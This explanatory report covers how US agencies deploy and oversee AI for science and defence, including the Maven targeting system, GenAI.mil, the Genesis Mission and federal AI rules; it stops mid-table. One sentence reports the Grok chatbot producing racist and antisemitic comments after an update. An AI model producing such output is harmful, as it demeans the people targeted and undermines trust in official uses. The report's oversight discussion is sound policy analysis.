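# How governments buy, govern and test AI systems for science and defence

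## Government AI deployments: what they are and who takes part

A government AI deployment is a public body's use of an artificial intelligence system in its own work. For example, a national laboratory may use AI to plan experiments, a ministry may use it to draft documents, and a military command may use it to look for targets in satellite images. Some systems do a single job, while others are built on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Governments mostly get frontier models from the private companies that develop them. The United States publishes more about its deployments than other countries. Its main users in science and defence are the Department of Energy, which owns a network of national laboratories, and the Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.

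A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training instead of hand-written rules. Developers train it by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits examples. A computer-vision model learns from labelled images to identify objects such as vehicles. A large language model (LLM) learns from web text, books and code, and can then answer questions, summarise and write programs. Vincent (2026) calls LLM output "convincing but not always correct" in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

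An agent is an LLM with software around it that lets it take actions. *Machine Learning Meets High-Energy Nuclear Physics* (2026) lists planning, memory and the use of external tools among an agent's parts. Many of the controls are applied at the step from text to action. *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (2026) describes an agent that runs a machine for depositing very thin films. The LLM writes a structured message, which ordinary software translates into a command. That software can also run safety checks before the machine acts. Other designs leave less room for checking. For example, an agent for an atomic force microscope, described in the same paper, runs the LLM's Python code directly.

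### The model, the platform and the use

A deployment has three layers. The model turns input into output. The platform is the software through which staff access the model, including user accounts and data connections. The use is the job they do with it. In the Maven Smart System, the US military's main targeting software, the platform comes from the data company Palantir and the LLM has been Anthropic's Claude. The use might be ranking aircraft for a strike or checking whether an ally may see an intelligence report. Civilian science also has platforms, such as ARCADIA, which Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) built as shared infrastructure so that each research project doesn't have to assemble its own robots and agents, according to Labcompare's *In 5 Years, Federal Lab Wants AI to Influence Every Experiment*.

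Approving one layer of an AI deployment, such as the platform, does not approve the others, such as the model. GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's portal for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) that its own chatbot would follow. The platform was already approved and running, but the new model still needed its own preparation and clearance. According to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), work on a version for sensitive data began in February, and in June an OpenAI official still expected to finish in early July, but the version launched on August 31.

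A model's clearance for one network does not carry over to another. The Department of War accredited ChatGPT Mil at Impact Level 5, which allows a cloud system to hold sensitive but unclassified data. For the classified Levels 6 and 7, the department signed separate agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies. *Pentagon Signs Agreements With 8 Companies for Classified AI Deployment* (Edwards, 2026) lists them. Claude, by contrast, ran on classified networks inside Maven while a contract dispute kept it off the unclassified portal.

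An Impact Level concerns data, so it doesn't show whether a tool suits a job. An officer can comply with it fully and still not know whether a chatbot should draft a report to Congress. Pentagon officials described doing this in June (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*).

A model can also be removed without removing the platform that uses it. In early 2026 the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. A federal judge ruled against the designation in August. The order applied to the model, so Maven's platform stayed in place but needed a substitute. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports Palantir's statement that its software works with many models. It also reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary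 for research and engineering, said that classified systems take a lot of work to integrate with and that he could not simply switch on other models. Both statements can be true, because even if Palantir's software accepts any model, the model still has to get onto the classified network first.

### A laboratory agent, a chatbot and a targeting system

PNNL (2026) reported in June that setting up an experiment on one of its laboratory robots can take weeks of discussion between a scientist and an engineer. Its AutoLabs agent turns the scientist's experimental goal into instructions for the robot. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, an agent called the Accelerator Assistant works on a running particle accelerator. Berkeley Lab says that when a physicist types a request, the agent finds the relevant machine signals, retrieves past data, writes the analysis scripts and interacts with the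 control system. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025) reports that the agent cuts preparation time by two orders of magnitude. That figure comes from the agent's developers and does not measure whether the experiment was the right one to run.

With agents of this kind a mistake can break something. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (2025) warns that a wrong command can have immediate physical consequences and that errors grow quickly over long chains of actions. Laboratories therefore ask a person to approve, though designs differ in what the person approves:

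- *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) describes a single sign-off. The agent presents the samples it may touch, the objective, a budget and the method, and the operator clicks once. After that the agent runs on its own, and software checks every step against the approved limits.
- *Lightfall* (2026), on a control platform for X-ray experiments, has the operator confirm each high-stakes action in the chat window. Safety systems outside the agent block unsafe commands, whether an LLM or a human issued them.

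A single sign-off relies heavily on the limits in the plan. Repeated confirmation requires steady attention from someone who may have already clicked "yes" many times that day. *Inside AutoLabs* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) reports that AutoLabs still needs an expert in the loop, even though it checks its own work for errors.

ChatGPT Mil is a chatbot for military staff that accepts questions and documents up to the sensitivity that Level 5 allows. It produces text such as summaries, checklists and drafts of procurement papers, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. The person who asked decides what to do with the text, and often nobody else will know that a model wrote it. Officials and service members have raised false output, amplified bias and mishandled sensitive information as risks, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*.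 Google's version on the same portal looks up search results before it answers, to keep the answer tied to real sources, but some users object that unreliable results could corrupt the answer. Any single error is unlikely to be dramatic, but Hale puts the portal's users at 1.5 million, so even rare errors will end up in many official documents.

In 2024, Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, according to CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book on the project. Computer-vision models scan live drone and satellite video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. The user can select a target, compare the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, order the strike from the same screen and watch the result. An LLM in the system lets analysts ask questions in ordinary language, finds patterns across thousands of detections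 and helps develop courses of action.

People decide at several points. Analysts validate the labels, and a strike request goes to the chain of command for approval, as Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, describes from fieldwork with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that humans select and approve targets, a position which Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report, sets beside United Nations experts' warnings about biased training data. Maven is in these terms a decision-support system: software that ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. (An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention.)

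Critics and defenders disagree about how much the formal decision is worth. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) argues that a commander now chooses among options that software has already filtered, and seldom sees the unfiltered situation. The speed of decisions adds to this concern. Probasco found that a targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven could match the performance of a celebrated Iraq War cell with more than 2,000, and that Army leaders hoped to make a thousand decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If those 20 people had to make all the decisions, each would have 72 seconds per target. CSIS holds that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its figures cover speed and scale and don't include the number of wrong targets. Soldiers did tell Probasco that one algorithm performed worse when the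 weather changed.

### How a model differs from conventional equipment

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who led Project Maven, told an audience in 2017 that "you don't buy AI like you buy ammunition," according to the Department of War's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He meant that an algorithm needs work throughout its life.

Updates are the clearest difference. When a developer retrains a model or replaces it with a newer version, the product's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced a run of racist and antisemitic comments after one update in 2025. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, recalled the episode while reporting that xAI had just won a defence contract. An agency's test results for last spring's model may therefore not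 hold for this autumn's. But freezing the version would prevent developers from fixing problems. The soldiers who saw performance drop in bad weather got a better algorithm because they could ask the developers to change it.

Testers can't work through a general-purpose model's uses as they would a radar's specification, because no complete list of those uses exists. GenAI.mil offers Gemini for staff paperwork. At Oak Ridge National Laboratory, researchers connected AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini models, to the Frontier supercomputer to improve scientific code. The work is part of the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's programme for AI in science. According to MeriTalk's *Oak Ridge National Laboratory Explores How AI Can Accelerate Scientific Discovery*, Oscar Hernandez, a computer scientist at the lab, said the system cut some tasks from months to days, though experts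 still review and test the code. Staff also find new uses themselves. Edwards reports that GenAI.mil had hundreds of thousands of agents within five months of opening, far more than any procurement office could have specified in advance.

Finally, the supplier can shape what the product does after the sale. Training can make a model decline certain requests. Separate filter programs can screen what users type and what the model returns, and whoever runs the platform can add more of them. Neowin reports safeguards at both levels for ChatGPT on the portal. A truck maker has no similar control over where an army drives its trucks. Suppliers see these usage restrictions as protection against misuse, but defence officials object to giving a private company a say in military operations. That disagreement led to the break with Anthropic, which wanted to rule out mass domestic surveillance and fully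 autonomous weapons.

### The parties

| Party | What it does | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Sets policy, pays, and answers for the result | Department of Energy; Department of Defense |
| Laboratory or command | Runs the system in daily work | PNNL; 18th Airborne Corps |
| Model developer | Trains the model and supplies updates | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Cloud host | Provides the computers and secured hosting | Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Oracle |
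| Integrator | Joins models, data and software into a working system | Palantir, ECS Federal |
| Tester | Checks the model or the whole system, before and during use | Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation |
| Legislature | Writes the law and votes the money | US Congress |
| Auditor | Examines spending and results from outside the agency | Government Accountability Office |

One organisation often fills several of these roles. Google develops models and hosts them. Berkeley Lab wrote its agent and also runs the accelerator. Reichel reports that a project there aims to put the lab's Osprey agent software into control rooms at seven laboratories. In Maven, by contrast, many firms share one role. Probasco counted at least 21 software and AI companies involved in developing it with the 18th Airborne Corps, and her interviewees put the number as high as 70. The contractor ECS Federal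 brought these companies in and, at times, dropped them. When a yellow box marks the wrong building, somebody has to be able to find out whether the fault lies with a sensor, a vendor's algorithm, the integration or the analyst who accepted the label.

The outside parties assess programs broader than any one model. The Government Accountability Office reported in April 2025 that the Pentagon still lacked a framework to guide its project to link sensors and commanders across the services. Maven is now a core component of that project.

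### From Project Maven to the 2025 agreements

In the memo *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (April 26, 2017), Deputy Secretary of Defense Robert Work ordered a new team to apply computer vision to drone video from the campaign against the Islamic State. Analysts had far more footage than they could watch. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, the team started with six members and at first concentrated on 38 classes of object. Cukor said at the time that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Google supplied technology until 2018, when it withdrew after employee protests, and Palantir replaced it soon afterwards. Also in 2018, the department founded the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) to spread AI across the services. In 2022 it folded the center into a new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence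 Office.

That office signed the agreements that brought in the frontier developers. On July 14, 2025, it announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million, to develop agents for "a variety of mission areas" (CDAO, 2025). Google was returning seven years after its exit. The announcement left the missions open, as Albon pointed out, whereas Work's memo had specified the footage, the campaign and the first task for the algorithms.

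### The tasks in order

Officials who want to put such a system to use have to:

1. set an objective that they can later check;
2. find the rules and the officials that govern the intended use;
3. choose a way to buy and write the contract;
4. settle with the supplier who may restrict the use;
5. evaluate the model for misuse and unsafe behaviour;
6. test whether the whole system works reliably for the people who will use it;
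7. for weapons, review the degree of autonomy and fix the role of human judgment;
8. approve the system for a network, then run it, monitor it and replace it when necessary;
9. publish records and submit to checks from outside.

In practice, programmes repeat earlier stages. The 18th Airborne Corps, for example, developed Maven in 90-day cycles, each with its own testing and feedback, and timed them to match its regular exercises.

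## Setting objectives that can be checked

An objective can be checked when it has a baseline (how things stood before the programme), a measure, a date and a person responsible for the result. Without a baseline, an agency can present almost any later figure as progress. The Energy Department's Genesis Mission has a very large aim and a precise schedule for getting organised. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 mostly sets targets for speed.

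### Where the goal of doubling came from

President Trump started the Genesis Mission on November 24, 2025, with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025). He told the energy secretary to join supercomputers, federal datasets, AI models and robotic laboratories into one platform, and compared the urgency to that of the Manhattan Project. The order mentions multiplying the return on research spending but gives no factor. The Energy Department added the goal of doubling it. Black Engineer's *2026 Futurist Awards Spotlight DOE’s Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the under secretary who directs the mission, wrote in an anniversary letter that his office had set that goal.

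Officials have given different descriptions of what is meant to double. Nuclear News' *DOE publishes 26 Genesis Mission AI challenges for energy and national security* (2026) quotes a department document from February 2026 that describes it as "the productivity and impact of American research and innovation". MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* reports that in November Gil applied the goal to the $1 trillion that the country spends on research and development each year. The department's Office of Science has a budget of about $8 billion, less than one per cent of that sum, so Gil is responsible for a total that he mostly doesn't control. He has also named the input (dollars) but not the output, and the result would differ depending on whether papers, patents or working reactors were counted.

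Some of his other goals are easier to check. In March he told Axios that he wanted quantum computers that are not prone to error by 2028, commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s and 100,000 trained scientists and engineers within a decade (*What's next for the Genesis Mission*, 2026). Whether a fusion plant is selling electricity, for example, can be checked without a baseline.

### The order's deadlines

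The order sets its deadlines in days, which give these dates in 2026:

| Due | Task | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| January 23 (60 days) | Send the White House a list of at least 20 challenges | Department published 26 on February 12 |
| February 22 (90 days) | Identify computing resources | Department slides from March list 17 infrastructure partners |
| March 24 (120 days) | Identify first datasets and models; plan how to add more data securely | The same slides show a security and user-vetting plan still in preparation |
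| July 22 (240 days) | Review robotic laboratories | The department's announcement that day did not mention the review |
| August 21 (270 days) | Seek to demonstrate an initial operating capability for at least one challenge | Video demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24 (one year) | Report to the president | Gil's office released an anniversary progress report |

Outsiders can confirm few of these. The 60-day limit applied to a document that stayed inside the government. The White House then had 30 days to review and expand the list, and the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026) came out on day 80. That timing is consistent with the document being submitted on time, but doesn't prove that it was. The order also doesn't require anyone to publish the annual report, and it's unclear whether the public progress report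 is the one that went to the president.

The platform demonstration came a month before its limit. It was a pre-recorded video, which the department showed at a Washington summit after several delays and false starts, and some of the audience felt let down, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026). The video presented a gateway through which researchers pick a commercial model and start work without a separate purchase. Staff at Oak Ridge had spent months on a single sign-on that works for laboratories, universities and companies alike. (The order also tells the energy secretary to set procedures for vetting users.)

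Whether this met the deadline depends on how strictly one reads "initial operating capability". The order calls for a capability that serves at least one challenge, but FedScoop mostly describes how users get access to the platform and what they will find there. Johney Green, who directs Savannah River National Laboratory, said he looked forward to using the platform "as it emerges". However, the order only required the secretary to "seek to demonstrate" the capability, subject to available money, which makes the deadline easy to meet.

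The same day, the department selected its first 278 projects. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 168 led by universities, 87 by national laboratories, 19 by companies and four by nonprofits, all with access to the platform. Officials expected to name the remaining large projects by mid-September, but did so on October 8. *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists 12 more large awards worth $159 million and six small ones, for a first-year total of 297. These figures show that the programme can pick teams and give them tools, but research results will take longer.

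### Money promised and money voted

*The Genesis Mission Executive Order* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2025) notes that an executive order cannot itself provide new funding. The department began with $320 million in December 2025, most of which went to national laboratories, according to *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape* (Zhang, 2025). In March the department opened a $293 million competition for teams to work on the challenges.

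By November 2026, industry partners had committed $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar help, and about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. The White House requested $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, but both chambers of Congress rejected the request. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices. The department is running on last year's funding levels under a stopgap that expires on December 11. Gil told FedScoop that money limits the scale of the mission.

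Where the money comes from also affects how to judge the results. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) found that most of the early funding came from the department's regular budget. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If some of the money came from other research, the gain from Genesis is what its projects achieve minus what that research would have achieved.

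### Twenty-six challenges, a few with numbers

The challenges range from fusion power and the electricity grid to particle physics, nuclear weapons production and the digitising of old nuclear records. In IFP's summary of all 26, three have numerical targets:

- design, license, build and run nuclear reactors at least twice as fast, with operating costs down by more than half;
- make decisions about the grid 20 to 100 times faster, and improve electricity cost and reliability by at least 10 per cent;
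- halve the time that planning and documentation take at hazardous nuclear facilities.

A fourth aims to cut the response to a nuclear threat from days to hours. Wording matters even when an objective includes a number. In slides prepared for applicants in March, the Department of Energy promises a grid improvement of "up to 10 percent", which an improvement of one per cent would satisfy. IFP's version says "at least" 10 percent.

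Shortly before the July awards, IFP argued that the department should choose fewer challenges and attach a quantified outcome to each. It pointed out that the Manhattan Project had one goal, compared with the department's 26 challenges. If the aim is cheaper electricity or nuclear cleanup, IFP argued, the department should state how much cheaper. Congress could then decide whether the result justified the money and ask for reports on progress towards it. IFP also wanted the department to decide whether its priority was the challenges or a general platform for scientists, because a programme designed for one may not suit the other. It conceded that some laboratories would lose out under a shorter list and that their senators and representatives would object.

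The department instead expanded its list, which had grown to 33 challenges by August as more agencies joined, according to GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026). In November Gil declined to judge the mission by a single spectacular result, arguing that shared tools should help many fields and that some will move faster than others. That is a fair objection to a single target, but IFP had proposed a handful, each with its own number. The proposal does suit engineering better than basic science. A team can promise a cheaper reactor by a certain year. Physicists working on the "Unifying Physics from Quarks to the Cosmos" challenge can't schedule a discovery, but they could commit to analysing the same data in half the time.

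The individual grants have a better check than the mission as a whole. According to the March slides, a small team gets $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months to build one research workflow that uses AI. It must then produce a quantitative assessment of whether the approach is on course for a "transformative" capability. At six months, or nine with an extension, the department decides whether the team may compete for $6 million to $15 million over three years. However, the slides don't specify a common comparison, so a team could choose one that flatters its results. The timetable is also tight. Proposals for the larger awards are due on December 17, less than five months after the department announced the first teams, although the department may move the deadline.

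### Speed as the objective at the Pentagon

On January 9, 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued its AI strategy, a six-page memo from Secretary Pete Hegseth. He ordered seven "pace-setting projects":

- **Swarm Forge** pairs elite military units with technology developers to find new ways of fighting with and against AI.
- **Agent Network** develops AI agents for battle management, from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike.
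- **Ender's Foundry** speeds up simulation.
- **Open Arsenal** is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".
- **Project Grant** is meant to move deterrence from "static postures" to "dynamic pressure with interpretable results".
- **GenAI.mil**, already open by then, is to serve all three million military and civilian staff, at every classification level.
- **Enterprise Agents** works out how to build and deploy agents for office work.

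Each project has one accountable leader, who shows progress every month to the deputy secretary and the under secretary for research and engineering. The future users of each system had to demonstrate it within six months, by July 9. The Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) has to define measures of how fast projects deploy, how quickly they complete a cycle of work, their use and their "mission impact". Hegseth said later funding decisions would rest mainly on use and impact. The memo doesn't provide for publishing the monthly reports, so the public can't tell from them whether the seven projects met the July date.

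Hegseth also told the CDAO to arrange with suppliers for the newest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models. (The same memo orders "any lawful use" terms into the department's AI contracts.) The target is ambiguous because "deployed" could mean that one office can use a model on an unclassified network or that every command has it on secret ones. The half-year wait for ChatGPT on GenAI.mil shows how far the department was from 30-day deployment, although it isn't a clean test of the target because it was a first installation, not an update to a model already in place. A useful progress report would give the median number of days from public release to deployment at each Impact Level.

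Hegseth treated slowness as a danger for several reasons. Developers release better models so often that a force using last year's models falls behind. Operators learn by using a system, and if their feedback reaches developers within days, updates can arrive faster than an enemy adapts. Rivals are also advancing, and GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* describes the memo as partly a response to China's military build-up. Hegseth therefore concluded that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

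The memo does not quantify either risk. The reasoning suits office work, where a person can correct a bad draft and a month's delay affects three million people. Hegseth applied the same rule to the Agent Network, where it fits less well because a strike cannot be undone. He also listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and none of the measures he named tracks errors. An official who must report on speed every month has a reason to deploy a weak system early and fix it later.

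User counts also show only that people are trying the tools, not whether their work is improving. GenAI.mil had more than 800,000 users by January 9, according to GovCIO, and Hale later reported 1.5 million, which would be half of the staff it is meant to serve. Those users could be producing worse documents faster.

### The objectives against the four requirements

| Objective | Baseline | Measure | Date | Who answers |
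|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double the productivity of US research | None stated | Dollars spent; output undefined | Within a decade | Gil |
| Faster, cheaper nuclear power | Past reactors, unspecified | Schedule at least 2x faster; operating cost down by over 50% | None for these targets | Idaho National Laboratory leads |
| First demonstrations of the seven defence projects | Not needed | Future users demonstrate the system | July 9, 2026 | One leader per project |
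| Newest models within 30 days | None beyond "months or years old" | Days from public release to deployment | Applies to each release | CDAO |
| Faster deployment | None stated | For the CDAO to define | Monthly | Project leaders |

The Pentagon's objectives are better on dates and responsibility, partly because it is easier to take responsibility for a delivery than for a scientific discovery. The nuclear challenge has the most useful measure, cost, because lower costs would matter to people outside the programme. None of the five has a numerical baseline, though the department could still compile one for nuclear power from the records of past reactors.

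### Turning "double research productivity" into a test

The challenge "Designing Materials with Predictable Functionality" is a good candidate for a measurable goal. The March slides include a promise to cut the development of a material from "decades to months", but do not specify which materials or the point from which time is measured. All numbers in the following example are illustrative.

Officials first have to define what counts as a result. Here, it is a validated material, meaning one that a laboratory outside the project has made and measured, and that meets a specification fixed before work began. The cost includes staff, instrument time, computing, failed attempts and the outside check. Productivity is the number of validated materials divided by the cost, so doubling it means halving the cost per validated material.

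The department then draws up 80 specifications, such as a battery material with a given conductivity. It randomly assigns 40 to teams that use the Genesis platform and 40 to teams that use their normal methods, with equal budgets. The laboratories' past record is the baseline.

| Group | Spending | Validated materials | Cost per validated material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past record, 2023–2025 | $64 million | 40 | $1.6 million |
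| Normal methods, 2027–2029 | $24 million | 20 | $1.2 million |
| With the platform, 2027–2029 | $24 million | 30 | $0.8 million |

The platform teams are twice as productive as the historical baseline and 1.5 times as productive as the teams using normal methods over the same period. The normal methods also improved, perhaps because of better instruments, and a programme that compared results only with the baseline would have credited that improvement to AI.

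Suppose also that $6 million of the platform teams' spending was computing donated by a company. If the accountants leave it out, the cost per material falls to $0.6 million and the platform appears to have doubled productivity after all. Partners have committed $2.5 billion to the real mission, so the department would need to decide whether to count donated computing before the work starts.

Counting only validated materials also guards against mistaking more proposals for more results. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. The scientists also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong need to check AI output. A platform that proposed ten times as many materials might therefore lengthen the wait for testing without producing any more validated ones. The time saving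 is self-reported, and many of the study's researchers work for Google, which sells AI models. Even if the figure is accurate, doing 40 hours' work in 33 raises output per hour by only about 21 per cent.

A doubling over ten years requires growth of about 7 per cent a year, or a factor of 1.23 after three years. If the period starts in January 2027, the goal could be that by the end of 2029 platform teams produce a validated material for at most 81 per cent of what the comparison teams spend, and by the end of 2036 for at most half. The director of the lead laboratory would be accountable for the result.

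A factor of 1.5 would put the platform teams well ahead of that schedule, but 40 specifications per group are too few to be sure. If spending is treated as fixed, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.05 to 2.1, which includes both a negligible gain and a doubling. About 62 specifications per group would rule out a doubling if the success rates stayed the same. Even the trial with 40 specifications per group costs $48 million, more than three times the largest standard award in the Genesis competition, so the department would have to plan the comparison across many projects before funding them.

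## Finding which US rules and officials govern a use

The rules for a federal AI system depend less on the model than on the information system it runs in and the decisions people base on its output. An official can find the governing rules by asking five questions in order:

1. Does the model run as part of a national security system? If so, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) and the agency's own policies apply. If not, the official turns to M-25-21, a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), and carries on down this list.
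2. Is the user a federal agency, or someone working on an agency's behalf? If not, M-25-21 doesn't apply.
3. Is the use basic or applied research? If so, M-25-21 usually doesn't apply.
4. Is the output a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on rights or safety? If not, the agency has only general duties, such as listing the use in its public inventory.
5. If it is, has the agency put the required safeguards in place, or does it have an exemption?

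### What counts as a national security system

A national security system processes classified information or directly enables military and intelligence missions, according to Security Buzz's *NSPM-12 Rewires the Governance of America's Most Sensitive Cyber Networks*, which summarises federal definitions. Systems involving weapons, command and control, or cryptology count.

A network that holds classified data is clearly a national security system. Officials can disagree about an unclassified one, because it's unclear how directly it has to support a mission. A chatbot that helps a headquarters write its travel policy probably isn't direct enough support, but one that plans fuel deliveries for an operation might be. Ownership doesn't decide whether a system qualifies, since civilian agencies and contractors also operate national security systems, and the Department of Defense has plenty of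 ordinary office software.

### The civilian rules

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), known as M-25-21, sets out the civilian rules. OMB director Russell Vought issued the memorandum on April 3, 2025, replacing one from the Biden administration. President Trump had already revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, but Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explains that the revocation didn't address what agencies had done under that order.

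M-25-21 covers the Defense Department too, when the department isn't using a national security system, although it doesn't have to inventory its individual uses. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the rules on high-impact AI. (OMB deals with buying AI separately, in M-25-22 and M-26-04.)

M-25-21 has two limits that matter for public science. It doesn't govern the use of AI to carry out research, unless the research is meant to develop an AI application for the agency. It also adopts a legal definition of "agency" that excludes government-owned facilities run by contractors, a category that includes most national laboratories. The University of California operates Berkeley Lab, for example, and Battelle operates PNNL. However, the memorandum also covers AI used on an agency's behalf, so a laboratory that used AI to sort grant proposals for the Energy Department would probably have to follow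 it.

A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of the following:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, credit, employment and other programmes;
- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
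- strategic assets, including information marked as sensitive or classified.

A use can be high-impact even if a person makes the final decision. M-25-21 also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, including hiring, medical diagnosis, work with hazardous chemicals, and robots that could seriously injure someone. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition has to explain why in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, and the agency normally has to publish a summary.

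For high-impact uses, agencies must follow seven minimum practices:

- **Testing.** They test the system before deployment in a way that reflects real-world outcomes. If they can't get access to the model itself, they can query the service and study its answers.
- **Impact assessment.** They write down the purpose, the expected benefit, the quality of the data, the costs and the possible effects on privacy and rights. Someone in the agency who didn't help to develop the system reviews the assessment.
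- **Monitoring.** They look for changes in the system, its data or the way people use it.
- **Training.** Operators learn to interpret the output of that particular system.
- **Human oversight.** People supervise the system and can intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Appeal.** People whom a decision harms can get a timely human review, "when appropriate".
- **Feedback.** Users and the public can comment, again where appropriate.

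Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to document these practices, and must stop any high-impact use that doesn't comply. The appeal offers limited protection, because the agency decides when one is appropriate and the memorandum doesn't give the public any rights.

### Chief AI officers, pilots and waivers

Each agency head appoints a chief AI officer, who sets up the process for classifying uses, tracks the high-impact ones and arranges independent review. A different official usually decides whether to accept the risk. M-25-21 puts that decision at the "lowest appropriate level" and encourages agencies to give it to the official who is accountable for the result. That official knows the work best but may also want the project to go ahead, so it matters that they see the independent reviewer's comments before accepting the risk.

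Only an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard. The officer must find in writing that, for a specific application, the safeguard would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The agency must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, and the agency normally publishes a summary with the reasons.

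A pilot of limited scale and duration doesn't need a waiver to be exempt from the seven practices, but the chief AI officer must certify it. The agency should apply the practices where it can and let people opt in and out when possible. "Limited" has no numerical definition, so an agency could keep calling a use a pilot for longer than it should.

### National security systems since June 2026

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he argues that earlier administrations slowed adoption with "undue bureaucracy" and let the government become dependent on single vendors. His policy has four "pillars":

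- **Adoption.** Agencies find missions where AI would help, and give staff the most advanced models "without delay".
- **Adaptation.** They use commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers, and build or customise their own where security or the mission requires it.
- **Assurance.** They make sure that systems are reliable, robust and controllable, and test them.
- **Accountability.** Commanders and agency heads answer for the protection of civil liberties.

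Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes NSPM-11 as a shift from governance first to speed first. The memorandum's restrictions on use are brief. The national security agencies may not develop or use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the civil liberties group EPIC, calls the references to constitutional rights lip service. The surveillance clause adds little, since the law already prohibited unlawful surveillance. The memorandum makes named leaders responsible for the limits but doesn't give them a procedure for finding violations.

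Under the supplier rules, agencies must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that missions depend on, or materially change it without federal approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the policy, agency heads must order its contracts terminated as far as the law permits, including its work as a subcontractor. They can make exceptions of up to a year, such as for testing or urgent operations, but must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The law firm Crowell reads the termination clause as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products (Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*).

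Much of the detail was still to come. By September 3, 2026 (90 days), officials had to:

- revise Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons;
- issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems;
- issue a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues";
- draw up a plan for secure computing, including a range for testing AI.

They had 120 days, until October 3, to speed up purchases of new models, start sharing data and models between agencies, set baseline security practices and submit standard testing methods for review. The White House expects those methods to be published only "where appropriate".

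The governance policy is the most important of these for an official trying to classify a use. NSPM-11 assigns it to OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, and requires them to keep it as close to M-25-21 as is appropriate, so the policy could restore high-impact safeguards. No public version seems to exist yet, but NSPM-11 doesn't require one, so officials may already be following rules that outsiders can't read.

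### What changed from the 2024 rules

NSPM-11 cancelled President Biden's October 2024 memorandum, NSM-25, and its "associated guidance". Like NSPM-11, NSM-25 (reproduced in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, 2024) calls for fast adoption, but with far more procedure. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) set out the details.

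| Subject | October 2024 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
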